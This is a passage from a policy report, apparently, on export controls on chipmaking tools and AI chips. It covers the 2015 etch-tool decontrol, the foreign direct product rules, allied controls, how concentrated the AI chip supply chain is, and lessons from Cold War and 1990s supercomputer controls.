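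In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, claimed that Chinese companies were making comparable tools in sufficient quantity. Its American members had an interest in the outcome because proof of a Chinese source would give them more equal access to foreign markets, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*. BIS opened a formal review in September and gave the public about two weeks to submit model names, production figures and sales data.

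Besides reviewing paperwork, BIS officials visited a company in China that made etching tools meeting the control's specifications, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) that was using a Chinese tool. The foundry's choice is much better evidence than a brochure, because it had a commercial reason to care whether the tool worked. In February 2015 the Under Secretary for Industry and Security announced in the Federal Register (2015) that all four criteria had been met. The announcement does not name the toolmaker or the foundry, give the number of tools that Chinese companies were producing, or compare their performance with that of American tools. Outsiders therefore have to trust the finding on quantity, the hardest criterion to establish for a machine.

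Removing the control took longer than the review. The United States had agreed to control etching tools as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 41 members change their common list only by consensus. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore sent the State Department a proposal to take to the other members. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) extended an existing licence exception to etching tools from May 2015, so companies could sell them to civilian customers in countries such as China without a licence. The exception also covered the software and know-how for developing and producing the tools, although the review's finding was only about the machines.

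In December 2015, the Wassenaar members agreed to delete the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed it from the US list on 20 September 2016, a little over two years after SEMI's claim.

The weak point of this decision was the 65-nanometre threshold. Leading chipmakers were by then making much smaller features, and the best American etching tools far exceeded the specification. Deleting the entry removed the control from all of these tools, even those much better than the Chinese tool that BIS had inspected. BIS could have proposed a lower threshold instead, which would have kept the control on the best machines. The May 2015 rule did this for one kind of lithography machine (which prints the pattern), moving the limit from 95 to 45 nanometres to keep up with the state of the art.

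The government later reversed part of the decision. By December 2024, paragraph 3B001.c, which BIS had emptied in 2016, was in use again for selected advanced etching tools, and exporters needed a licence to send them to China. The earlier finding did not prevent this because it concerned less advanced tools.

A decision to allow exports is easier to reverse for machines than for software, because an etching tool needs spare parts, repairs and often the maker's engineers. BIS used this dependence in its December 2024 rules. It created an exception that allows some Chinese factories to buy older kinds of equipment, but suppliers cannot use the exception to maintain or repair the advanced tools those factories already own.

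### Rival toolmakers and the reach of US rules

Japan and the Netherlands, like China, are alternative sources of chipmaking tools. Tokyo Electron in Japan competes directly with American companies in etching and in deposition, which lays thin films of material on the wafer. In the Netherlands, ASM International makes deposition tools and ASML makes lithography machines. If the US government restricts only American companies, these firms can take over at least some of the lost sales.

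The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reported that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States, and that much of this equipment depended on American technology or on chips made with that technology. The US government has tried to prevent such purchases by extending its own rules to foreign goods and by getting allied governments to impose similar controls.

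The foreign direct product rule extends US licence requirements to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS has written several versions, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations and buyers. It added two for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. One covers the most advanced tools going to Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The other covers a wider range of tools, but only when the sale involves certain companies. BIS marks these companies with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, its blacklist, because of their links to advanced chip production. BIS wrote that this second version was partly meant "to address foreign availability concerns".

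A foreign tool can fall under these rules if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the product of American technology, or if it contains a part, such as a chip, from such a factory. Most of the rules' reach comes from this last condition.

Suppose a Malaysian company designs and builds a deposition machine that contains a control chip from a Taiwanese factory. If the factory used an American etching tool to make that chip, the Malaysian company needs a US licence to sell the machine to a Footnote 5 company. Not knowing how the chip was made doesn't help the seller much. BIS has concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip inside a foreign machine is a warning sign, which the seller must resolve before proceeding. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content also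 doesn't apply if the machine contains a US-origin chip in a listed category, however little the chip is worth.

The rule is much broader than anything the government tried with encryption software. It works only because chipmaking tools have many parts, and American equipment is hard to avoid in the supply chain for those parts. It also depends on foreign companies believing they have something to lose. The Malaysian firm might want to keep buying American components, which gives it a good reason to obey. A company with no American suppliers or customers would have much less reason to, and over time the rule gives companies a reason to do without both.

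The December 2024 rules still give foreign availability some weight. If a Footnote 5 company can get a foreign-made tool that does the same job and does not need a US licence, BIS will consider applications case by case, unless the company's Entity List entry sets a different policy. This is much weaker than Part 768, because BIS considers only the individual sale and can still refuse it, and the control stays in place.

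### Controls by allied governments

One big advantage of allied controls over the foreign direct product rule is that the government with authority over the seller enforces them. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced licence requirements for certain advanced chipmaking tools in 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement, where members had agreed to the etching decontrol, was a poor place to negotiate new controls because Russia is a member and every change needs consensus, so like-minded governments adopted similar rules separately. In September 2024 BIS published a set of controls on advanced technologies whose title described them as consistent with those of "international partners".

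BIS then rewarded cooperation in its December 2024 rules. Companies in listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, can generally ship from home without a US licence under the two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. BIS said it listed these countries because their governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and have their own legal power to restrict the tools. For the most advanced tools, companies in unlisted countries are also exempt if their government adopts equivalent controls. The exemption does not apply to companies whose parent companies are in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

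Countries with "equivalent" export rules on paper can still make different licensing decisions. If the US would refuse a licence that the Netherlands or Japan would grant, the Chinese buyer gets its tool from the ally and the American company loses the sale. The exemption for listed countries depends on where the seller is, and the rules set no minimum for how strictly its government must review applications. The US could instead have required American licences for every Japanese and Dutch tool, but this would have meant disregarding two allies' own decisions, and the wider arrangement needs their cooperation.

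### Tools made in China

Neither of these approaches does much to restrict a Chinese toolmaker's sales to a Chinese factory. The rule for Footnote 5 companies legally covers some of these sales, because it applies to transfers within a country as well as exports, and the machine may contain a chip made with American equipment. But the US government has no way to inspect the transactions, and the Chinese government doesn't want to help.

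BIS has therefore tried to keep the Chinese toolmakers from getting what they need. A company anywhere needs a licence to send an item on the Commerce Control List to China if it knows that the item is for developing or producing the main kinds of chipmaking equipment there, and the buyer or its parent is headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS widened the range of equipment this covers and added companies to the Entity List, some of them specifically to impair their ability to make chipmaking tools.

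Several Chinese companies already compete in the main processes other than lithography. Naura and AMEC sell etching and deposition tools, and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary sells machines that clean wafers between steps. The 2015 determination, made before the restrictions that began in October 2022, shows that at least one Chinese company could make a serviceable etching tool when its customers could still apply to buy American ones. The recent controls therefore cannot fully explain China's progress.

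The controls may be speeding it up, though. A Chinese chip factory that can buy any machine in the world has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic one. If the factory cannot be sure of getting foreign machines or spare parts, it has a reason to order from a domestic supplier, which can then fix its machines' faults in real production. BIS wrote that China had responded to the controls by funding domestic toolmakers, supporting research and building more facilities. It also wrote that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so much of this spending would probably have happened anyway. It is hard to say how much of the effort the controls caused, just as it was hard to separate the effects of the encryption controls from low demand.

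The legal test covers only whether a comparable product is available now, so a control could pass at first and still create the foreign competitor that later makes it fail. Developing competing machines takes longer than developing competing software, and it has to succeed at every step of production. A Chinese factory with excellent domestic etching tools still can't make the most advanced chips efficiently without equally good lithography machines.

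## Why would AI chips be harder to copy than encryption?

The case for controlling AI through its hardware has two parts. It is hard to make good machines for every step of chip production, and chips are physical objects, so each additional user needs another set.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things a developer needs to build a model. Anyone who gets hold of data or a published algorithm can copy it. People are hard to measure, and their civil liberties limit how far a government can direct them. Governments can detect, withhold and count compute, and only a few firms can supply it.

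This matters because AI developers need a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that the computation used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. If that trend continues, a developer who can't get more chips will fall behind, although more efficient training methods reduce the need for them.

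### What a second user needs

Suppose that in 1995 someone wanted to give a friend abroad a strong encryption program of 500 kilobytes. The program fitted on a floppy disk, and a 14,400-bit-per-second modem could send it in under five minutes. The friend could run it on a computer he already owned. The sender still had the original and could give it to a hundredth friend as easily as to the first.

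Suppose one company has a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the size of xAI's Colossus in 2025, and another company wants the same. If each chip costs $30,000, the chips alone cost $6 billion. Renting them would cost $9.8 billion a year at the $5.60 per chip per hour that Sastry and colleagues estimated for a three-year Amazon contract, though a customer that large would presumably negotiate a lower price.

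The cluster also needs a building and a lot of electricity. An eight-chip H100 server uses 10.2 kilowatts, so 25,000 of them use 255 megawatts. Networking, storage and cooling bring the total to about 300 megawatts, roughly what 250,000 American homes use on average. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a large facility costs up to several billion dollars, and wrote in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for big chip orders. Getting power can take even longer. According to Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of how few suppliers there are at each stage of the AI supply chain, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

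Each additional cluster of AI chips costs about as much as the first, if factories can make enough chips. A company that gives away half its chips has half as much compute left. If border inspectors stop half of a buyer's chips, the buyer's cluster will be half the size, unless the buyer orders twice as many.

### Detecting, withholding and counting

A cluster the size of Colossus is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe buildings as large as several football fields, with heavy cooling equipment and a complicated process for getting permits and power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A government could watch that many with satellites, but satellites could not have found people running PGP at home.

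Finding a large data center, however, doesn't reveal what it is used for. Most hold general-purpose computers, and an outside observer cannot easily tell whether one is training an AI model. A determined government could also put a cluster underground, at considerable extra cost, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built this way.

A company could also hide a cluster by splitting it up. If it spread 200,000 chips over 20 sites, each site would use about 15 megawatts, no more than many factories. Training across sites is difficult because the chips normally have to combine their results at every step, but newer methods let them do so much less often. Ansari's engineering review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised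 only once every 38 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 100 times larger, and nobody yet knows whether the methods will keep up with the leading models. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves where states might cheat on an agreement, because of the risk of secret data centers and split training.

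The owner of AI chips can easily withhold compute by refusing access or unplugging them, but nobody can withhold a method that has been published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, a public-key method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Until a chip is sold, the power to withhold it belongs to a manufacturer that the US government can regulate. After the sale, that power belongs to the buyer. The claim that chips are easier to control than encryption is therefore much stronger for unsold chips than for those already abroad.

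Chip sellers keep some influence over buyers after a sale because chips become outdated quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because companies must keep buying new generations to stay competitive. A threat to cut off future supply meant little to someone with a working copy of an encryption program, but it matters more to a company that wants to train leading models. It matters less to a buyer content with last year's chips, which keep working.

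Counting chips is useful because chips of the same model are nearly identical. An H100 can do up to 990 trillion operations a second of the kind used in training. At 30 percent of that rate, the share Sastry and colleagues assume chips reach in practice, a cluster of 200,000 does about 5.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A regulator who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore estimate that the cluster could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about four days. In the 1990s, officials had no way to know how many copies of an encryption program existed.

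The chip count gives a ceiling on how much computing the owner can do. It does not show what the owner is computing, and better methods can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. The count is also most reliable on the day of sale. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but, as Ansari notes, chips give off no such signal and are hard to track once they change hands.

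### The supply chain, step by step

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia sells most AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI trends, covers Google, Amazon and AMD as the next largest designers. Google has long designed its chips with help from Broadcom, and Amazon gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Design is probably one of the easier steps to enter, since a new company can hire engineers, but it then needs someone to make the chip.

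Engineers use design software to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip. American companies had 96 percent of the market for this software in data from around 2021, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. This chokepoint is the most like encryption, because customers can copy the software. The supplier's main protection is that designers need updates for each new manufacturing process.

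Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used in chip factories. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines may be able to produce advanced chips, but much less efficiently. Three companies run the most advanced factories: Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Each costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that the know-how for getting enough working chips out of one is also hard to replicate.

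The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Joining the memory to the processor is called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative to CoWoS at a similar scale or yield (the share of finished chips that work).

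Packaging and memory are better places to apply a control than chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor silicon. Restricting advanced factories would therefore also affect phone and laptop makers, while restricting CoWoS or high-bandwidth memory would affect almost nobody outside AI.

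Contractors next mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, which Nvidia names as contractors in its annual filing. This work is spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico, and is much harder to trace than chipmaking. Finally, a company has to build and run a data center. The three biggest cloud companies have most of the market, but any company with enough money and electricity can enter it.

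The table uses Akimitsu's shares and index values, which he compiled in July 2026, mostly from 2025 market data.

| Step | Who can do it | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia has about 86%; Google, Amazon and AMD have much of the rest | not available |
| Design software | Three firms have 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML only | about 10,000 |
| Most advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | not available |
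| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC has about 90% | 8,100 |
| Server assembly | Several contractors in many countries | not available |
| Cloud data centers | Three firms have 63% | 1,410 |

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers in its middle stages. A government that wants to control AI compute gains the most by restricting lithography and packaging, where one company does nearly all the work in each, and the least by restricting finished servers.

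An export control also depends on where the suppliers are. Belfield notes that the important ones are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are friendly to one another. But China has a chokepoint too. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu argues that a higher gallium price would hardly matter, because the metal is a tiny part of a chip's cost, but that manufacturers can't make those chips without it.

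### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

People who favour hardware controls often compare chips with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "compute security", which means knowing where the high-end chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states. Belfield compares the number of suppliers. Citing a 2019 work by Doyle, he reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one company.

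The number of manufacturers matters because a barred buyer needs only one willing seller. Suppose each manufacturer has a 5 percent chance of selling to that buyer in a given year, independently of the others. The buyer's chance of success is then 5 percent with one manufacturer, 26 percent with 6, and 95 percent with 59. Real manufacturers are not all equally careless, but having fewer of them makes controls easier to enforce, and officials can get to know a single company very well.

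The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it covers everything on the nuclear list but only the chipmaking steps with the fewest suppliers. A chip factory also buys plenty of things that many companies make. This only slightly weakens Belfield's argument, since a country must complete every step to make advanced chips, and one step with few suppliers is enough to stop it.

Small leaks also matter less for chips than for uranium. A country needs only some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but a few dozen diverted chips are far too few for a leading cluster. The analogy with uranium fails once a model has been trained, because anyone who has the model can copy it, whereas each additional bomb needs more uranium.

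### How long the concentration might last

Belfield thinks the concentration is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. It took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies have kept high profit margins despite rivals' attempts to compete. This is good evidence about companies that compete for profit, but weaker evidence about a government that can't buy the product and will pay for a domestic version at a loss.

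Some of the concentration is already declining. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching, cleaning, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, though lithography was still a serious constraint for China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that relies on the narrow supply chain, acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic chain that produces some notable AI chips. Chokepoints can also loosen when suppliers expand. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC had a strong commercial incentive to build more capacity.

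An ordinary export control only needs chip production to stay concentrated while the control is in force. More ambitious proposals need it to stay concentrated for longer. One is to build chips that stop working unless a government renews their licence, which is feasible only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That is five and a half to eight years in total, and he warns that production could become less concentrated over a similar period.

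### A trained model is a file

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties. They rated trained models low for how easily a government can detect or measure them, medium for how easily it can withhold them, and high only for concentration, since few companies can produce a leading model. By these ratings, the case for hardware controls is strongest while a developer is building a model and much weaker once the model exists.

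A trillion-weight model stored as a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The weights alone fill 13 H100s, so in practice the recipient needs two eight-chip servers to run it. At $30,000 a chip, the 16 chips cost about $480,000, and the servers use about 20 kilowatts. A company that wants to match the 200,000-chip cluster that trained the model needs another 200,000 chips.

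That is far more than the friend with a floppy disk needed, but many companies and nearly all governments could afford it. Serving many users at once still takes thousands of chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so a government short of chips could run a copied model for a few analysts but not for a whole country.

Some developers publish their models, so nobody has to steal them. Other developers have to guard their model files. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Ansari notes that a terabyte leaving a company's network may be somewhat easier to spot than a smaller file.

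## Did earlier controls on computing hardware hold?

The United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers for about half a century, which makes these controls a useful test of whether being physical is enough to make a product controllable. The controls worked reasonably well for most of the Cold War, when only a few companies could build such computers and they sold a small number of large machines. They broke down in the 1990s, when buyers could get similar performance from parts sold by the million.

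### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which exports to the Soviet bloc to restrict. Most NATO countries and Japan eventually joined. The committee was not based on a treaty, but members could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, the US government required a licence for nearly every computer going to a communist country. According to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Krige and Daniels, 2023), the main goal of the US system by the 1970s was to stay at least one technological generation ahead, so it aimed to delay access to technology more than to deny it.

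Accounts differ on how well this worked. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) called the Cold War computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which hostile countries had secretly acquired powerful Western machines. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, list a number of smuggled mainframes and supercomputers but still conclude that CoCom worked. They add that Soviet agencies made poor use of the machines they got. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all bid against one another for the same IBM computer.

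*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three cautionary lessons from CoCom: the list of controlled goods grows, the goods leak anyway, and the allies quarrel. The list grows because almost any advanced technology indirectly helps an army, and because politicians turn to export controls in a crisis. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the US government pressed its allies to tighten controls even on ordinary personal computers. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives more companies a reason to cheat.

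Leaks were a serious problem by the early 1980s, when about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The best-known quarrel came after Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that made its submarines quieter. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French firms were supplying similar equipment. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China, because Chinese firms make good use of foreign technology and American allies have much more trade to lose.

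There is also evidence that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet technology purchases and concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own programme, and nobody can fully separate the effects of the controls from those of the inefficient Soviet economy, which Lind and Mastanduno think mattered more. Still, if the Defense Department's figures are right, the Soviet Union was at least four years behind after a decade of theft on a huge scale.

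### Raising the threshold

Personal computers were the first machines to escape the controls. They were small enough to carry across a border, and consumers bought millions of them from manufacturers all over the world. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the simplest models, such as the IBM PC-XT. From then on the government had to decide which computers were powerful enough to control.

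The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, at first kept a joint list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that also accounts for the length of the numbers in each operation. Ordinary machines soon reached it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

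American negotiators wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996, US rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while the seven countries barred from buying encryption products could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. The table shows the main changes, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

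| Date of change or announcement | Threshold (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
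| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. The government was setting the limit just above the most powerful servers it expected companies to sell widely, and those servers were getting both faster processors and more of them. The 28,000 limit was slightly above the rating of an eight-processor server. The 190,000 limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, although each Itanium, at 6,500 MTOPS, was hardly faster than a 6,100-MTOPS processor that had been due in late 2000.

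By 2004 a new desktop computer was typically rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the supercomputer threshold of 1992. But the government raised the limit further than the market required. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 2002) found that, of ten companies the administration had expected to sell 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002, only Unisys was making them. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign availability, because the industry had made its case informally. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS. The government could probably have kept licensing such a small trade, so it weakened the controls on the largest machines partly by choice.

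### Where a threshold could hold

Goodman and colleagues had tried to put the threshold on a firmer basis. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important military task needs a powerful computer, a hostile country has everything else it needs for that task, and governments can control the computers. The lowest sensible threshold is therefore the performance of the best computer that governments can't control or the best one the hostile country already has, whichever is higher. The highest is just below the performance that the next important military task needs.

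They put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000, and a group of military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have covered both groups. But they expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. By their forecast, computers that nobody could control would soon be powerful enough for the tasks at the bottom of both groups.

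This argument was weakest in its judgement of what governments could control. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 1998) criticised the study by Goodman and colleagues for offering no empirical evidence for its figures and never estimating what tracking the machines would cost. The study gave only a rough threshold, with tracking becoming difficult at somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. The GAO also found that China, Russia and similar countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. This doesn't refute Goodman and colleagues, who were mostly worried about American machines leaking through dealers, but it suggests that the government gave up some control while it could still restrict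 supply.

Looser rules also made the remaining controls harder to police. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers in violation of the rules, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it that year. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the US government had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

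### Linking cheap computers

Buyers could also avoid the threshold by clustering, which means connecting many ordinary computers and giving each one part of a calculation. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (GAO, 2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 for a single computer. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so the ratings of about 20 of them would add up to 70,000.

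In 1986 India's weather bureau got an American Cray supercomputer, but the safeguards on it kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own from processors sold on the open market. Their Param 8600 of 1992 used 64 processors and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. China's Galaxy-II, a more traditional supercomputer with four tightly connected processors, passed its official tests the same year at 400 million operations a second. Goodman and colleagues wrote that Chinese industry had been unable either to build competitive supercomputers or to import the ones it needed. The controls therefore seem to have held back countries that tried to copy a supercomputer much more than those that assembled one from ordinary parts.

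A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match single large machines. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software would otherwise have done. The State Department nonetheless thought that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control effectively.

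The MTOPS rating was also a poor measure of performance. It depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and took little account of memory or the connections between processors. In 1997, experts convened by the Defense Department found that it could misjudge a computer's real performance by a factor of two. In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance, a weighted rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, measured in trillions per second. The new measure was better, but it could not stop anyone from connecting several computers that were each below the limit.

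### Whether denial is harder now

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), treats the MTOPS controls as a precedent for the AI chip controls. Buyers got around them by combining weaker chips, performance rose so fast that officials had to keep changing the limit, and China invested more in its own industry. He argues that thirty years of technology spreading around the world have left the United States much less able to deny it to opponents. He also cites satellites and drones, where American restrictions encouraged foreign companies to build competing products.

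Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but thinks the effect is too small to justify the damage to American companies. He doesn't measure the effect or the damage. He credits the success of controls on designs for military jet engine components largely to the protection of know-how. Advanced chipmaking also depends on know-how that few companies have, so the jet engine may be a closer precedent than the drone.

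Clustering also works differently with AI chips. In the 1990s the government controlled finished computers while companies sold ordinary processors almost everywhere. The AI rules control the chips themselves, so a buyer combining uncontrolled parts has to use weaker chips, which need more electricity and networking to get the same result. The computing power needed for a particular weapons calculation stays the same or falls as methods improve, so cheap computers eventually become powerful enough, but a company trying to train a leading AI model needs more computing power every year. Lewis's precedent therefore applies better to uses of AI that need a fixed amount of computing than to training leading models.

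### Many buyers or a few

Personal computers became impossible to control because dozens of companies sold millions of them to anyone who asked. Supercomputer makers usually sold directly to the customer and helped install the machine, so they knew where it was. Workstation makers sold many of their machines through dealers, resellers and firms that built them into larger systems, so no single company could follow every machine from the factory to its user. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, dealt directly only with large corporate accounts.

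AI chips fall in between. The biggest buyers take tens of thousands at a time, which resembles the supercomputer market. But the servers pass through contractors in many countries, and middlemen resell some of them. There are also far more units than Goodman and colleagues thought easy to track, since a single cluster the size of Colossus has 25,000 servers.

However, the number of machines a buyer needs matters as much as the number sold. AI chips are harder to track than supercomputers were, but each missing one matters much less. A one percent leak from 5,000 workstations in the 1990s would have been 50 machines, about three times as many as the Russian weapons laboratory obtained. A one percent leak from a million AI chips would be 10,000 chips, or one-twentieth of a 200,000-chip cluster.

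That advantage shrinks as the chips age. Goodman and colleagues assumed that computers become uncontrollable about two years after they go on sale, partly because owners replace them and the manufacturer loses track of the old ones. The same could happen to AI chips if data centers sell their old ones to smaller companies. Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom often failed because it could not track goods after they left the factory, and they favor a registry of who owns each advanced AI chip.

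## What do the AI chip rules restrict, and how have they changed?

The American rules on AI chips use a performance threshold, as the supercomputer rules of the 1990s did. A chip above the threshold needs a licence before it can go to China, and officials decide which applications to approve. Since 2022, the government has moved the threshold to cover chips that Nvidia designed to avoid it, and has started approving sales of some chips far above the threshold.

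### Total processing performance

The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A combined multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, as it usually does in the speeds chipmakers advertise.

An H100 does up to 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it does about 1,979 trillion, which gives 15,832. Chips do more operations a second when the numbers are shorter, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this, so a company can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed on longer numbers. As a rough check, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

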